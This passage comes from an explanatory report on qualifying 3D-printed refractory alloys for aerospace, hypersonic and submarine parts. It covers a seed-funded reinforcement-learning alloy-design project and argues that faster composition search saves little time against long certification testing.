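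How hard a part is to qualify also depends on how long it must last. The National Academies' *Statistical and Data-Driven Methods for Additive Manufacturing Qualification* (2024) contrasts a spacecraft thruster that may run for only 10 hours with a B-52 airframe that must last for decades. Engineers can test the thruster for its whole working life, but they need models to predict how the airframe will age. According to the same source, the US Air Force took seven years to become willing to test-fly fused deposition materials, which are usually plastics, on a crewed aircraft.

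At least one printed refractory alloy has entered service. The manufacturer ADDMAN says its printed C-103 thrusters have worked in space. But C-103 was already a familiar aerospace alloy, and a thruster is one of the easier parts to qualify.

### Aerospace and defense uses

Zhuang and Rielli mention hypersonic vehicles, next-generation engines, heat protection and nuclear-powered submarines, as well as replacement parts for aircraft, spacecraft and naval systems. These uses have very different demands:

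| Use | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Hypersonic vehicle | Strength in very hot air, rapid heating, a durable coating |
| Jet engine | Creep resistance over thousands of hours, low weight in spinning parts |
| Heat protection | Low weight, resistance to repeated heating |
| Spacecraft thruster | Thin, gas-tight walls, repeated firing |
| Naval systems | Resistance to seawater and shock, long service |

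3D Printing Industry reports that hypersonic vehicle parts in one US project must withstand more than 1,100 °C for extended periods under heavy stress. The naval case for refractory alloys is less clear. Most parts of a submarine never get nearly that hot, and Zhuang and Rielli do not say which ones would need them.

Navies, however, want faster replacement parts. The Australian company AML3D (2025) says it delivered printed components for a US Virginia-class submarine in less than five weeks, compared with 17 months by traditional manufacturing. The parts were copper-nickel and still had to pass tests before installation. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reports that local suppliers made parts for the British submarine HMS Anson, and that its crew installed them during maintenance in Australia. The Australian Submarine Agency's *Australian additive manufacturers take next step towards AUKUS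 submarine opportunities* (August 2026) describes a program to help Australian printing companies qualify as suppliers to the US and UK submarine fleets.

A spokesperson for the shipbuilder Austal told Janes that private investment in 3D printing was slow because demand was "sporadic and uncertain". A UK defense project found that inconsistent certification of parts was one of the main barriers to wider use, according to IMTS.

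Zhuang and Rielli's project, "Intelligent Additive Manufacturing of Refractory Alloys via Reinforcement Learning", is one of eight with seed grants from Security & Defence PLuS, according to ASU News' *ASU academics drive collaborative security, defense research across Indo-Pacific* (2026). The funder is a program run by ASU, UNSW and King's College London, not a defense agency. King's College London links it to AUKUS, the 2021 security agreement between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The grant was not among the five projects on the Arizona Board of Regents' profile of Zhuang.

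Security & Defence PLuS's *New 2026 Seed Grants Focus on Technology, Resilience and Security* (2026) says that the grants support early work with outside defense partners and should lead to larger funding. The researchers' work with unnamed defense research agencies fits that purpose, but they have not said whether any agency has provided money. By comparison, the US Army gave a University of Arizona team $3.1 million in March 2025 to develop refractory alloys and a second grant of $5 million later that year for work on printing hypersonic parts.

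### What faster alloy design can shorten

Computers can greatly shorten the search for a composition. In ASME's *Printing a Stronger Aluminum Alloy*, Mohadeseh Taheri-Mousavi describes using machine learning to narrow about a million possible aluminum alloys to 40. The chosen alloy matched the predictions when printed. But Taheri-Mousavi says of printed metals in general that "we cannot certify the properties", because the properties are not yet consistent enough for critical uses.

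Suppose a new engine alloy takes ten years to reach service, including two years to find the composition. If an agent cut the search to one month, the project would still take more than eight years, because faster design doesn't speed up creep tests, powder deliveries or FAA reviews.

Rewarding the agent for powder supply and consistency between prints could still save time later, because the alloy it chooses might need fewer trial builds and cause fewer production delays. Paul Gradl of NASA warns in 3D Printing Industry (2026) that one weak step in printing or finishing can lead to scrapped parts and months of delay.

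The closed loop also has to stop before qualification begins. NIST says even a minor process change requires complete requalification, and Glaessgen and colleagues say changing a printer's hardware or software can mean months of new tests. If the agent finds a slightly better composition after that point, the manufacturer may be better off keeping the old one.

Faster design would therefore help most with parts that are quick to qualify. If a short-lived thruster needed two years of alloy design and one year of testing, cutting the design work to a month would reduce the total from three years to 13 months.
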